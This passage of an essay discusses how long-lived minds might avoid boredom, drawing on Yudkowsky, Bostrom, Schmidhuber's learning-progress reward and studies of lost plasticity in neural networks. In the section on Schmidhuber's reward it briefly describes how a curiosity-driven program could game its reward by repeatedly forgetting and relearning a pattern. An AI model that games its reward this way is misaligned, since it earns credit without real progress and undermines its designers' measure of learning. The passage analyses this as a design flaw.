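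New tastes also bring less novelty when the things they apply to are simple. In his 2002 essay, Yudkowsky considers connecting the pleasure of eating to a new sense. If that sense is no more complex than the sense of taste, it will become dull just as quickly. A taste for music or mathematics lasts longer because there is more to discover.

### Other minds and chosen difficulties

Other minds can supply surprises that no amount of private thought would. A friend changes, makes new jokes and has new troubles. In a game against a good opponent, each improvement by one player gives the other a new problem. This remedy requires little change to the mind, but it works only if the others keep changing. *The Immortal's Dilemma* points out that even an open system will eventually return to an earlier state unless it keeps expanding or receiving new elements.

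Sharing can also use up novelty faster. A reader of *Complex Novelty* suggested that once minds could copy insights directly, only an insight new to everyone would count as a discovery. Suppose a billion insights exist and each mind finds one a day. A mind working alone would take 2.7 million years to find them all. A million minds that never duplicated work and shared every result would finish in 1,000 days. They could keep some of the fun by not telling one another the answers, much as people avoid spoilers.

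In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" world, where technology is so advanced that nobody's effort serves any practical purpose. People could still choose to climb a mountain on foot or work out a proof without help. Some readers of Yudkowsky's posts doubted that such self-chosen difficulties would satisfy them. One said that ignoring an easier method could not bring "true victory", and another, commenting on *High Challenge*, said that a real challenge needs the possibility of failure.

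A chosen task can at least meet the second requirement. A climber who refuses a helicopter may still fail to reach the top, and people still play chess although any phone can beat them. The first objection applies more strongly to someone who wants the result than to someone who wants the achievement. A doctor who wants to cure patients has no reason to work without the best tools. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* reports that one answer Bostrom considers is a "gift of purpose", in which a friend wants something that only you can do. No machine can take over that task, because its value depends on who does it.

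### Removing the feeling of boredom

The most direct remedy is to remove boredom and change nothing else. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Bostrom accepts that this is technically possible but says it would have "an ethical cost", because it would take us further from an ideal about how our attitudes should relate to the world. On this view, interest can be more or less fitting. Paint does not become more interesting because someone watches it dry for a century with constant fascination.

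Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from how interesting a life objectively is. Editing the mind can remove the feeling, but the life may still become objectively less interesting, since he expects each extra year to bring less and less of interest once people have had the important ideas. Removing boredom could even speed up the decline, because a mind content with anything would have less reason to look for something better.

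The opposing view is that felt satisfaction is enough. If Peer enjoys every table leg and harms nobody, it is hard to say who his life is bad for. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether he was describing human boredom or only his own, since many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year. Another pointed out that minds that needed ever more complex games would consume ever more energy, while those content with *Mario Kart* could live much longer on the same share of energy.

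Standards of interest also vary between minds. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with a stricter sense of boredom, who would study one day in the life of one human and find the rest of our civilisation repetitive. This is a problem for Bostrom, who needs a standard that doesn't depend on the observer. Most people would refuse a pill that made them delighted to count blades of grass, and this is the usual objection to the satisfaction view. But they would be judging by their present tastes, so their refusal doesn't prove that the grass-counter is missing anything. The disagreement is about whether understanding and achievement are good in themselves or only because of how they feel, and no fact about memory or intelligence can settle that.

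Partial editing is less controversial. Yudkowsky observes that nobody wants to get bored with breathing, and that a scientist shouldn't get bored with changing beliefs to fit the evidence. He would exempt the lowest and highest levels of a mind's activity from boredom and look for novelty in between. His example is a conscious chess computer that enjoys its games until it gains access to its own code. It then sees the same program running in every game, and the games all look alike. Such a mind could stop looking at its code, or stop being bored by it, without losing interest in chess.

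Not every mind needs boredom to explore. Yudkowsky considers a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would search for better methods as long as searching was likely to yield more paper clips overall, then use the best method repeatedly. It would stagnate without discomfort, and this would not be a failure by its own standard. He argues that humans, by contrast, have come to value novelty for its own sake, whatever evolutionary purpose it first served.

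### A reward for learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, has turned curiosity into a quantity that a program can maximise. His program includes a model that tries to predict, and so to compress, everything it observes. A sequence that it can predict well has a short description. The reward is the number of bits by which learning shortens the description of the same observations:

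reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

His first version, in 1990, rewarded the program for prediction errors, so that it would explore what it couldn't yet predict. But the static on an untuned television never becomes predictable, so the program could watch it indefinitely. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in the program's predictions. The table shows why that helps, using invented figures for the bits needed to describe three sequences of 1,000 binary digits.

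| After this many lessons | Pattern already learned | New, learnable pattern | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 40 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |

The known pattern brings no reward because there is no improvement left to make. The noise is surprising every time, but it brings no reward either because its description never gets shorter. Only the new pattern brings a reward, of 300, 400 and then 260 bits, and by the fourth lesson it is as boring as the known one. This closely matches Yudkowsky's account, in which a Rubik's Cube is rewarding while the solver's model of it improves, but no longer rewarding by the hundredth cube.

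The total reward from any fixed set of observations is limited, here to 960 bits. A program can keep earning reward only if it keeps finding observations with patterns it has not yet learned. When those run out, every activity earns zero, and the program has no reason to prefer one to another. It would then have stagnated, even if it did not feel bored. It could never be certain it had reached that point, though, because no program can find the shortest possible description for every set of data. Some of what looked like noise might still contain a pattern too complex for its model, and a larger model might find it.

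A program that counts only its gains could cheat by repeatedly forgetting the pattern and relearning it, gaining credit for the same 960 bits each time. If it counts losses too, the 960 bits lost by forgetting cancel the gain. The formula also doesn't measure importance, so a bit saved on a bus timetable counts as much as a bit saved on the laws of physics. It describes well why attention moves on, but it isn't enough to determine whether a life spent learning bus timetables would be good.

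### When the learner wears out

A mind may also stagnate in a world full of new patterns because it has lost the ability to learn them. Artificial neural networks sometimes lose this ability. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler network without hidden layers could achieve. The later tasks were no harder, and a new network could still learn them. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones.

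The networks had become worse at learning partly because many of their units had stopped responding to any input, while some of their connections had grown very strong. Dohare and colleagues restored variety by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. With this change, the networks kept learning through thousands of tasks.

Later work has refined the repair. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reset a unit only when its past activity suggests that it has effectively become inactive. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that resetting individual connections works better than resetting whole units in small networks and in those that use layer normalisation, a common way of keeping signals in a steady range. The repair sacrifices less than the other remedies because it discards mainly the parts that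 were contributing least. However, these networks were much simpler than any mind that might last for centuries, and brains may wear out differently or not at all.
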